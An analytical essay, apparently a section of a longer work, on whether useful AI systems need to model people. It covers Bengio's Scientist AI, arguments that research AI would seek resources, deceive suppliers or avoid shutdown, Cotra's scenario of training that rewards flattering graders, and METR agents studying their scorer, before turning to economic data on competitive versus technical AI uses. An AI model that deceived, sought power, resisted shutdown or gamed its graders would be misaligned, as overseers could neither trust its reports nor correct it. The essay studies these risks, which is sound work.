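A Scientist AI has a world model, which proposes theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true. If the sales manager asked whether the hospital's head buyer would accept an offer of $90,000, it might answer 30%. Answering takes a grade 2 model of the buyer, but the system would have no stake in the sale and would not try to bring it about.

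Bengio and colleagues also want a Scientist AI to separate what people say from what is true. Suppose its training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". An ordinary language model learns how likely people are to write such a sentence. A Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence about its writer, and separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

Even a pure forecast can influence people. If a trusted system predicts that a candidate will lose, some of her supporters may stay home. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking their proposed Scientist AI about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect, so that it has no reason to consider how its answer will affect the vote.

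A Scientist AI is meant to be safe because it has no goals, so it can know about people, which a STEM AI is kept from doing for safety. This gives it some uses that a STEM AI lacks. Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to help with research on safer AI, and to act as a guardrail that estimates how likely another system's planned action is to cause harm. A guardrail that couldn't predict how people would react would miss harms that depend on their reactions, such as a bank run.

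This approach leaves the knowledge available to anyone who wants to use it. An operator could ask a Scientist AI which message would win over the head buyer, send it, report the reply and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would turn the system into an agent, and they rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent it. A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues more formally that the predictor itself will not become an agent, because training never rewards a prediction for its effects. The paper grants that people could still use the predictor as part of an agentic system.

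Hubinger raised a deeper doubt about microscope AI, a related proposal in which people train a predictor and study what it has learned. He thinks a model that can answer "what is the best action for this person to take?" probably has to search through possible actions, so it already does some planning. A Scientist AI that predicts skilled negotiators would face the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting an agent does not require being one, and a chemist can predict a reaction without taking part in it. But it is hard to predict a strong chess player's next move well without being able to find strong moves.

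### How much does a useful system have to know?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thinks an AI system without a model of people would be much less useful. An AI system could do an enormous number of things, and people want only a few of them. Each yes-or-no fact about what they want can at best halve the possibilities, so picking one plan out of about a million takes at least twenty such facts. A system with more of these facts is more useful and understands people better. Shah thinks that lacking them will limit how useful a system can become in many domains.

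Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that people, or systems that don't model people, would have to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones. A chemist can do this by asking for a catalyst that makes ammonia below a certain temperature and lasts a year. Because she has specified what people want, the system only has to supply the chemistry. This works when a short description captures what matters, as it does for a theorem. It works badly when the chemist discovers what she wants only by seeing what the system produces, which is common in open-ended research.

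Shah also sees human modeling as a matter of degree, and he expects the degree to depend mostly on the task. Sales and marketing are full of information about people, while physics has little. AlphaFold shows that at least some valuable science can be done without modeling people. Shah is more doubtful about scientific reasoning in general. Without human examples, a system would have to discover how to reason by a process like evolution, and he expects learning from people to be far easier.

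Technical tasks also reveal something about the people who set them. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a transit system is for humans, so even a careful specification contains information about them, and that a puzzle contains information about its designer. From a specification with seats 45 centimeters wide and extra trains at eight in the morning, a system can infer roughly how big people are and when they work. This is a minor worry, because those facts don't show it how to deceive an engineer. The worry grows with a large collection of such tasks, from which a capable system might piece together much more.

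Today the leak hardly matters, because developers usually start from models trained on a large part of the internet. AlphaEvolve and the agents that failed to write an acceptable AI research paper were both built on general language models. Bengio and colleagues argue that such models learn human goals and behaviors, including self-preservation and deceiving others, along with human language. They eventually want to train a Scientist AI from scratch, but their short-term version adapts an existing leading model, so it would start with that model's knowledge.

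Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. Training only on scientific papers would still teach an AI something about people, since researchers try to convince reviewers in their papers. Either choice would probably reduce performance, and a company would be reluctant to accept that while its competitors trained on everything. This is why Shah thinks work on avoiding human models is worthwhile only if developers can do without building the most useful systems.

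If someone accepted the drawbacks and built a research system that knew almost nothing about people, doing research might still make it strategically aware, so that it planned with an accurate picture of what power would bring. People have given four reasons to think it would. The arguments from obstacles and resources are mainly about how a system uses knowledge in planning, and the arguments from graders and transfer are mainly about how it would acquire the knowledge or skill.

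### New obstacles

Barnett and Gillen, who work at MIRI, consider AI systems that could cure cancer or run something like the Manhattan Project. The people who assign such a task can describe the result they want but not the steps, and the obstacles are varied and hard to predict. Because the system can't store a solution to every obstacle in advance, it has to work out solutions as it goes, and it can recognize a solution only by whether it leads to the result. Barnett and Gillen conclude that the system will behave as if it is pursuing outcomes.

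They express this roughly as

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

Here a is the system's early actions, s is the later state of the world, and g is whether the goal was reached. MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and ε is a small number. Once you know the later state of the world, learning the system's early actions tells you almost nothing more about whether it reached the goal. If the goal is a working fusion rocket, developing a better alloy and successfully lying to the steel producer are equally good ways to reach it.

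This point about planning makes the argument worrying, but it implies only that a research system would have no built-in preference for plans that avoid people. Whether the system would know how to carry out plans that depend on people is a separate question, and Barnett and Gillen offer examples to show that it would. A rocket designer may have to renegotiate with a steel producer or find another one, and a mathematical AI has to explain very complicated results to humans. Barnett and Gillen also list other people's labor among the resources a project can run short of.

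The argument that an AI would cope with such obstacles relies on generalization: if it has overcome a hundred obstacles, it can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. But a stubborn salesman may not be the same kind of obstacle as a cracked weld. If the system has only ever dealt with metal, we can infer little from its record about how it would bargain. It also might not need to bargain, since staff could do that.

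How much of the contact with other people the staff can keep depends on how fast the project has to go. Barnett and Gillen have in mind an AI that speeds up research thirtyfold, which means doing about 97% of the work. If dealing with suppliers, regulators and colleagues makes up 10% of a project and people keep all of it, the project can go at most ten times as fast, even if the AI does everything else instantly. For a thirtyfold speedup, the staff would have to hand over at least two-thirds of those dealings. They could keep all of them if the project needed only a fivefold speedup.

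### Computing power and money

A system can have reason to seek power even when it has no rivals. More computing time helps a chemist's simulations whether or not anyone else is working on her catalyst. Astra settled more of the Erdős conjectures once researchers paid for further attempts. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that greater control over one's surroundings, including people, helps with almost any goal. So a system that planned well for a purely technical goal would have a reason to seek resources and to avoid being switched off before it finished.

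A system can want more processors without having a model of people, but it may need one to get them. If the lab's computers serve requests in the order they arrive, the system only has to join the queue. If a manager decides, it helps to predict which requests she will grant, which is grade 2. Persuading her that a colleague's project is about to fail, and that his processors should go to the chemist, is grade 3.

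The argument shows that a planner would find strategic awareness useful, but not that it would have it. Shah suggests that a system that wants resources has a reason to study the world that contains them, and might learn about people quickly once it started. Barnett and Gillen likewise argue that hard science requires a system to direct its own learning, because waiting for humans to choose what it learns would slow it down too much. A system that starts out ignorant of people may therefore learn about them later. Shah thinks a science-only system would be the safer choice while it is only somewhat smarter than humans, but he finds it much more frightening at far higher levels of ability.

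Both steps depend on the system having goals beyond the problem it was given. In the Erdős benchmark, the researchers set a spending limit and Astra worked within it. A fixed budget doesn't remove the system's reason to want more, but it leaves the system fewer ways to get more and makes an attempt to exceed the limit easier to notice.

### Human graders

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then an AI researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, imagined a company that trains a system to do research by having people grade its work. The grades depend on what the graders believe, so training favors a flattering report whenever an honest one would score lower. Cotra argued that a capable system would come to understand its graders' psychology, even if every task was technical, because that understanding would earn it higher grades.

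Suppose a grader catches a missing control experiment 95% of the time but a sample that is too small only 40% of the time. Reports with small samples then pass 60% of the time, and training will reinforce them. The system doesn't need to represent the grader to learn this. The pricing programs used a table of profits to learn to avoid price wars, and a research system could similarly learn which shortcuts get past the grader.

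Developers could test which of the two has happened by telling the system that a statistician will grade its next reports. If it only learned a habit, its samples will stay small. If the samples grow and the system takes shortcuts elsewhere instead, it is modeling the grader at grade 2. Developers could avoid this pressure in training by using mechanical checks, such as proof checkers, where they exist.

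How much information about people an AI gets in training also depends on what its graders look at. Shah and Garrabrant agreed that feedback on results can contain almost no information about people, while feedback on how a system reached its results contains much more. Shah guessed, with made-up figures, that grading the process might multiply the human information in a physics system's training by ten but add only about 1% in sales, where the task already involves so much of it. Developers who graded only results to limit this information would lose one way to catch a system that gets good results by bad means.

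An AI system can study how it is scored even when its task is technical. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents in a technical test seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scorer.

### Skills that transfer

If solving technical problems and handling opponents rely on enough of the same abilities, training an AI in one might also produce skill in the other. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found such a connection between games and mathematics. They trained small language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game, then gave them eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table shows average scores on the eight tests, in percent.

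| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains for the first three models are striking because the games contained no mathematics lessons. They are much smaller for Llama, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and for the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained to reason. So some of the improvement may come from drawing out abilities that the raw models had but did not use.

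Liu and colleagues also looked at which patterns of reasoning carried over from games to mathematics, using GPT-4.1 to label them. Late in training, the models worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. In one poker game, a model noticed that its opponent had held a king in both earlier rounds and adjusted its betting. The habit of looking for patterns transferred to mathematics, where it no longer involved an opponent. The matching example there is noticing that three consecutive integers always add up to a multiple of three.

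The worry about a research system is that skill learned from mathematics would carry over to dealing with opponents. This experiment tests transfer in the opposite direction, but one of its side results is more relevant. Before training, the model won 49.6% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash in Truth and Deception, a game about misleading another player. After training on tic-tac-toe alone, which involves no talking or bluffing, it won 79.9%. Training on the negotiation game raised this only a little further, to 82.8%.

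This result is limited evidence. Tic-tac-toe still has an opponent, though an extremely simple one, and a version of the model tuned to follow instructions, without any of this game training, won 75.5%. The tic-tac-toe training probably mostly taught the model to use what it had already learned, including what it had read about people who lie.

A direct test would be to train a language model further, only on proofs and chemistry problems, and measure whether it got better at bargaining and bluffing games. To find out whether the training had taught these skills or only brought out skills the model already had, researchers would have to repeat the test with a model that had never read about people. That model would need another way to learn the rules of the games, and it might be too weak at chemistry for the comparison to mean much.

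## Are the most valuable uses of AI competitive ones?

A developer who limits an AI system to technical work gives up what the system could have earned elsewhere. Hubinger thinks the loss would be small because technical work alone is worth so much. Carlsmith expects business, war and politics to create strong incentives for strategically aware systems. Both may be right, because the people who pay for an AI system are often not the ones who benefit from it. For example, a system that moves a contract from one supplier to another can be worth a great deal to the winner and nothing to anyone else.

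### A contest for one contract

Suppose the hospital's contract will bring $100,000 in profit to whichever supplier wins it. The sales manager's firm and the rival both spend money on demonstrations, samples and proposals, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed this kind of contest in 1980 to study how much people spend on seeking favors from governments. If the manager's firm puts in x units of effort at a cost of c each, and the rival puts in y units, the firm's expected profit in thousands of dollars is

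100 · x / (x + y) − c · x

The firm should add effort until one more unit brings in only what it costs, which happens when

100 · y / (x + y)² = c

The rival's condition is the same, with x and y swapped and its own cost d in place of c. Dividing one condition by the other gives x / y = d / c, so a firm whose effort costs half as much per unit as its rival's puts in twice as much effort.

When effort costs each firm $1,000 a unit, each puts in 25 units. Each wins half the time, so it wins $50,000 on average, spends $25,000 and nets $25,000.

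Now the manager's firm buys an AI system that writes proposals and halves the firm's cost per unit. The firm puts in 44.4 units for $22,200, while the rival cuts back to 22.2 units, which also cost $22,200. The firm wins two times out of three and nets $44,400, and the rival nets $11,100. If the rival then buys the same system, each puts in 50 units at half price, so they are back to spending $25,000 each and winning half the time. The table shows what the manager's firm nets, in thousands of dollars, before it pays for the AI.

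| | Rival without AI | Rival with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firm without AI | 25 | 11.1 |
| Firm with AI | 44.4 | 25 |

The firm would pay up to $19,400 to be the only one with the system, and up to $13,900 to catch up with a rival that has it. At any price below $13,900, each firm does better by buying whatever its rival does, so both buy. At $10,000, each firm ends up with $15,000 instead of the $25,000 it had before AI, and the vendor collects $20,000. Both firms would be better off if neither bought, but each would do even worse as the only one without the system.

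This assumes that the contest produces only a winner. But the hospital now receives 100 units of proposals and demonstrations instead of 50, which may help it choose better gloves. If they mostly repeat each other, the hospital's buyers have twice as much to read without learning much more.

When firms compete on price, customers gain more directly. Suppose delivering a box costs each supplier $10, and AI route planning cuts this to $8. If only one supplier has the planner, it can charge just under $10, take every order and keep nearly $2 a box. Once both have it, competition pushes the price toward $8, and the hospital saves about $2 a box. As in the contest, each firm would pay to be first and ends up with roughly the profit it started with, but deliveries now use less fuel and time.

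### Knowing first and finding out

In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer made a similar distinction about information in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*. He separated foreknowledge, which is learning early what everyone will soon know anyway, from discovery, which is learning what would have stayed unknown if nobody had looked.

If a trader learns tonight that frost has ruined part of the coffee harvest, and everyone else will learn it tomorrow, she can buy 1,000 bags at $200 and sell them the next day at $220. Her $20,000 gain is what the sellers would have made by waiting a day, and there is no more coffee than before. If the early news cost her $15,000, she is still $5,000 ahead, but the traders as a group have spent $15,000 to move money among themselves. A forecast a few days before the frost might have let growers cover their plants.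 Hirshleifer's starkest result, that foreknowledge has no social value, applies when people can only trade, but foreknowledge does have social value when someone can act on it in time.

He used this to question the usual view that inventors earn too little. His example was Eli Whitney, whose cotton gin affected the value of land suited to cotton. Such an inventor can buy the land before announcing the machine, and might in principle earn more this way than the machine is worth to society.

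William Nordhaus's work suggests that innovators rarely keep most of the gains from new technology. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he estimated that US innovators kept, as extra profit, about 2.2% of the benefit of new technology between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copy a new method and prices fall, so the gain spreads to everyone who buys the product.

If the chemist's catalyst would save its users $100 million, the average innovator would keep $2.2 million of that. A company expecting that share would not pay $5 million for an AI system that could find the catalyst, even though society would gain $95 million on net. Shares vary widely, since the owner of a drug patent may keep much more than 2.2% and a mathematician who proves a theorem usually keeps nothing.

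What buyers will pay for AI is therefore a biased measure of its social value. They would pay up to $19,400 for the proposal-writing system, although it may have produced nothing, and only a small fraction of what the catalyst is worth. Research and cost-saving engineering or logistics probably have more social value than contests, but contests do much better when measured by what buyers will pay, which is how companies decide what to build.

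### What people use AI for

The largest counts of AI use come from the companies that sell it. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sorted a week of Claude conversations by the occupation that normally does such work. Computing and mathematics accounted for 35% of conversations on Claude's consumer website, and management tasks had grown from 3% to 5% in three months. In June, Anthropic (2026) also sorted conversations by what they produced. The most common products were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

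Consumers mostly ask ChatGPT for practical guidance, writing and information. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reviews data OpenAI released in October. In September 2026, practical guidance made up 28.1% of requests and writing 21.4%. Programming, mathematics and data analysis together made up 4.6%, down from 13.5% in July 2024. Seeking information, which includes questions about products for sale, made up another 20.2%, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). Only 32.2% of requests concerned work.

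Anthropic's 35% and OpenAI's 4.6% aren't directly comparable measures of how much users program, because Anthropic classified by occupation and OpenAI by topic. OpenAI also left out its coding agent, Codex, and all its enterprise customers, so its figures miss many of the people who pay most for AI. Business customers may lean even more toward technical work. In September 2025, Anthropic found that users who reached Claude through its developer interface did more coding and office work, and less writing and education, than visitors to its website.

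OpenAI's categories of ChatGPT use don't separate competitive uses from others. Its seven topics include neither sales nor politics, so a bid for a hospital contract, a candidate's speech and a wedding toast all count as writing. Writing made up 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages in June 2025, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) uses a finer list of 165 work activities, such as programming, analyzing business data and developing marketing content. But "developing marketing content" covers both a leaflet meant to take a rival's customers and one that tells patients when a clinic is open.

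Partial figures suggest that selling accounts for a modest share of AI use. *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (El Observador, 2026) reports that sales tasks made up 9.2% of Claude use in Uruguay, compared with 25.9% for computing and 4.6% for architecture and engineering. But Uruguay is one small country, and its most common single use was schoolwork.

*Work at the Frontier*, a study for OpenAI by Chin and Richmond (2026), found that workers in many occupations outside marketing also ask ChatGPT for help with marketing. TechInformed reports that marketing accounts for 8.9% of messages from people in other fields, and that a quarter of those messages are about promotional materials. Promotional materials therefore account for about 2% of these workers' messages.

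Competitive uses of AI may be growing faster than other uses. Between November 2025 and February 2026, automated sales and outreach, such as researching possible customers and drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share of traffic through Claude's developer interface. So did automated trading work, such as watching markets and proposing investments. The trading systems are close to Hirshleifer's case of foreknowledge. However, both shares may still be small, and some people who receive cold emails may welcome the offer.

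Counting conversations also gives a recipe the same weight as a merger plan. An alternative is to weight each conversation by how much computing it uses, since people presumably use more computing on work they value. Anthropic found that tasks typical of marketing managers, who earn about $80 an hour, use about 2.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as tasks typical of editors, who earn $37. Weighting by tokens would therefore give marketing more weight. It would also give technical work more weight, since building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation. But token use is a noisy measure of value. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

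Even in science, researchers tend to use AI more for the stages that involve readers. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. The table compares the Claude chat sessions with how researchers usually spend their time, using figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

| Research task | Share of Claude research sessions | Share of researchers' time |
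|---|---|---|
| Analyzing data | 33.7% | 27.6% |
| Writing and communication | 32% | 16% |
| Collecting data | 11.5% | 28.6% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 7.1% |

Writing and communication take up twice as large a share of the sessions as of researchers' time. Data collection's share of the sessions is less than half its share of researchers' time, probably because much of it requires physical work and equipment. So "research" in the usage data is not the same as grade 0 work. The extra writing doesn't make research competitive, though, since a scientist who asks Claude to fix her grammar isn't trying to beat anyone.

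By number of uses, most AI use is not competitive. The figures support this only roughly, because whether a piece of writing is competitive depends largely on its purpose, which the categories don't record.

### What countries spend

Usage data describe what people do with AI now. Spending totals give some idea of what they would pay for if AI could do more of the work. The figures below are rounded and cover the US in 2023. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a federal agency, estimates research and development (R&D) spending, and the military figure comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Council of Supply Chain Management Professionals, an industry group, estimates logistics costs, and trade forecasters estimate advertising spending. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit, adds up federal lobbying and campaign spending.

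| Purpose | Spending in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Logistics | $2.3 trillion |
| Research and development | $940 billion |
| Military | $916 billion |
| Advertising | about $350 billion |
| Federal election campaigns | about $7.5 billion (half of a two-year cycle) |
| Federal lobbying | about $4 billion |

Research and logistics together come to about $3.2 trillion, roughly two and a half times the total for the other four rows. The country spends about eighty times as much on research as on campaigns and lobbying combined.

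The rows overlap, however. About $140 billion of the defense budget goes to research, development and testing, and the armed forces also spend a great deal on moving and maintaining equipment. Although an army exists to face opponents, the mechanics who service its trucks do not have to think about those opponents. Meanwhile, drug companies spend part of the R&D total racing each other for the same patent.

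The table also has no row for competing in business. Firms don't report what they spend on bargaining, matching a rival's discount or predicting what it will release next, and the total could be as large as the military budget.

Low spending doesn't show that influence is worth little, either. Tullock was puzzled that people spend so little on politics when governments hand out so much money. If the central purchasing bill would cost the medical supplier $5 million a year and a $100,000 lobbying campaign has a one in ten chance of stopping it, the campaign is worth an expected $500,000 in its first year alone. An AI system that made such campaigns much more effective could be worth far more than lobbyists cost today, though it would probably be worth less once the other side had one too.

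### Is a quarter of the economy persuasion?

In a well-known 1995 paper, *One Quarter of GDP Is Persuasion*, the economists Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer estimated that persuading people accounts for about a quarter of the US economy. They judged how much of each occupation in American statistics consists of persuasion, counting lawyers in full and supervisors at a large fraction, then added up the shares by income. A quarter of US output in 2023 would be about $7 trillion, more than all six rows of the table combined.

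The fractions are judgments, and halving them all would halve the estimate. A bigger problem for measuring competition is that much persuasion is cooperative. A supervisor who persuades a roofer to wear a harness has no opponent, because both want the roofer to get home safely. If a third of all persuasion aimed to beat a rival, competitive persuasion would make up about 8% of the economy, or $2.3 trillion, the same as logistics. The third is a guess, and there seems to be no good measurement of it.

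The supervisor is still doing grade 3 work, because she plans to change what the roofer does. So McCloskey and Klamer's figure overstates how much of the economy is competitive, but it is a better guide to how much of it consists of influencing people. The figure deserves little weight when the concern is AI systems that compete, and more when the concern is AI systems that are good at influencing people. Even then, the persuasion experiments suggest that much of this work needs facts and patience more than a detailed model of the listener.

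### Cyber operations

Computer security, including attacks, is both technical and adversarial, so it fits neither side of the comparison. A system built for software engineering would be good at much of it. Counting it as engineering would make technical AI look more harmless than it is, but counting it as competition would often overstate how much modeling of people it requires.

The grade varies with the stage:

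- Finding a flaw in a program is grade 0, because the code stays the same while the system searches it.
- Staying hidden inside a company's network is grade 2 if its security staff look for intruders and respond to what they find.
- Writing an email that gets an employee to give up a password is grade 3.

The research firm Gartner put worldwide spending on information security at a little over $200 billion in 2025. Part of this spending goes into a contest like the one for the hospital's contract, in which a bank pays for better defenses because thieves have better tools. If AI halved the cost of effort for both the bank and the thieves, each side's odds of success would stay the same.

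Finding flaws before a program's release is different, because each repair is permanent and society gains from it, as it does from a discovery. Suppose a program has 40 flaws and an AI system can find 38 of them. If the program's developers run the system first and fix what it finds, a thief who later runs the same system will find nothing. The thief gains only from the many programs that nobody has checked or updated.

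An AI that never models people could therefore do valuable defensive work, but it could also use the same ability to do serious damage in an attack. For cyber operations, a low grade of modeling is weak evidence that an AI is safe.

### Research or broad automation?

Leaders of the large AI companies tend to expect the biggest benefits from research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has listed five ways AI could help humanity, and three of them depend on research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI's effect on scientific progress to be greater than its other effects.

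Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen) argued against this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to private R&D. Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public R&D, since governments spend less but their research spreads more widely, which brings the total to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

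They estimate that 10% more labor across the economy would raise output by about 6%, while 10% more R&D would raise it by a little over 1%. The country also spends about twenty times as much on all labor as on researchers' labor. If a system could replace any worker, most of the money would come from replacing workers who aren't researchers. Companies also have less reason to use AI for research because the firm that does it captures little of the gain.

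The simplest objection is that the official estimates may understate R&D's effect, because the spread of ideas is hard to trace. Erdil and Barnett grant this but doubt it would change their conclusion. They note that even if R&D caused all the growth not attributed to labor and equipment, its effect would be about half of labor's.

Another objection is that economic output is the wrong measure. A cure for cancer might add much less to output than it is worth to patients. Amodei and Hassabis were talking mainly about benefits to humanity, and Erdil and Barnett replied mainly in terms of growth and revenue. Both sides can be right, because broad automation may bring in more money even if research does more good.

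The two sides disagree more directly about AI systems that improve AI. If AI could make itself better, and the better AI could then do more research, a small part of the economy might come to drive the rest. Erdil and Barnett think this process would soon run short of computing power for experiments, because ideas and experiments are poor substitutes for each other. They call rapid self-improvement unlikely but, because they consider the evidence poor, do not rule it out. The case for research as the most valuable use of AI depends more on this possibility than on any of the growth figures.

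Erdil and Barnett also expect research to be among the later jobs that AI takes over completely, because it involves so much besides reasoning. They took 14 tasks from an official description of medical scientists and judged that only six could be done with language, logic and mathematics alone. Five of the six involve an audience: teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, conferring with health departments and industry, and advising physicians. The sixth is standardizing drug doses. Most of the other eight involve tissue samples, toxic materials or laboratory equipment.

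This complicates the proposed exception. In medicine, on their labels, the work that involves the least modeling of people is the hardest for today's language models to take over, because it is physical. Without a laboratory, a language model can mostly do only communication work. Mathematics is different because it involves no toxic materials and a proof doesn't need an audience to be correct. OpenAI's October manuscripts suggest that AI can get far ahead in such a field before it has automated most ordinary jobs, but they don't show that medicine will follow.

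If Erdil and Barnett are right, Hubinger was too optimistic about STEM AI, because a system that only did research would miss most of AI's economic value. But the rest of that value is mainly in driving, nursing, bookkeeping, cooking and retail, where workers spend few of their hours trying to beat a rival. A nurse has to predict how a frightened patient will react, which is grade 2 modeling of a partner rather than a rival. So broad automation would require more modeling of people than research does, but most of it would not be competitive.

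### Counting firms and counting tasks

Almost every private company has competitors, so counting by firm makes nearly all business use of AI competitive, including the software that schedules the vans. Counting by task can give a much smaller share. Suppose the medical supplier has 50 employees, of whom 34 drive, pack or plan deliveries, 8 do the accounts and look after the computers, and 8 work in sales and purchasing. At most the 8 in sales and purchasing do competitive tasks, and if they spend half their time on forecasts and paperwork, only 8% of the firm's hours go to dealing with rivals, buyers and suppliers who have interests of their own.

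Anthropic competes fiercely with other companies, but most of its work is not itself competitive. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that as AI agents spread through the company, it produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. By August, the agents that employees worked with interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Writing code does not require predicting OpenAI's next move, though closing a sale requires a model of the customer, and processing a contract may require anything from reading it to bargaining over it.

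But Anthropic wants more code per person partly because it has rivals. Tullock's formula applies here because the effort in it can be of any kind. Suppose two laboratories race for a catalyst patent worth $100 million, and their effort is experiments. An AI system that halves the cost of an experiment is worth up to $19.4 million to the first laboratory to get it and $13.9 million to the second. The system models only metals and gases, so competition can raise the price of an AI that has no model of competitors. If the race produces the catalyst a year sooner, society gains too, although it may pay for many of the same experiments twice.

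Competition probably accounts for a large part of what companies will pay for AI, so by that measure the most valuable uses may well be competitive. But this doesn't mean the systems have to be good at strategy. Finding out which abilities developers have a reason to build requires counting tasks rather than firms, and most of the hours and spending go to tasks that involve no opponent.

As AI speeds up technical work, competitive work can become a larger share of what remains. Suppose a bid for the hospital's contract takes 80 hours of technical work, such as costing and route plans, and 20 hours of negotiation. If an AI system makes the technical work ten times as fast, it takes 8 hours, and negotiation rises from 20% of the total to 71%. Speeding up the technical work further could then save at most 8 hours, while automating the negotiation could save up to 20.

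Something similar may be starting at Anthropic, where Wilmers and colleagues find that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. Hiring managers there put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise. Autonomy and judgment are not the same as skill in dealing with opponents, and Anthropic is far from a typical company. But if technical AI works as well as its developers hope, customers who bought it to estimate costs and plan routes will have increasing reason to ask for a system that can also negotiate.
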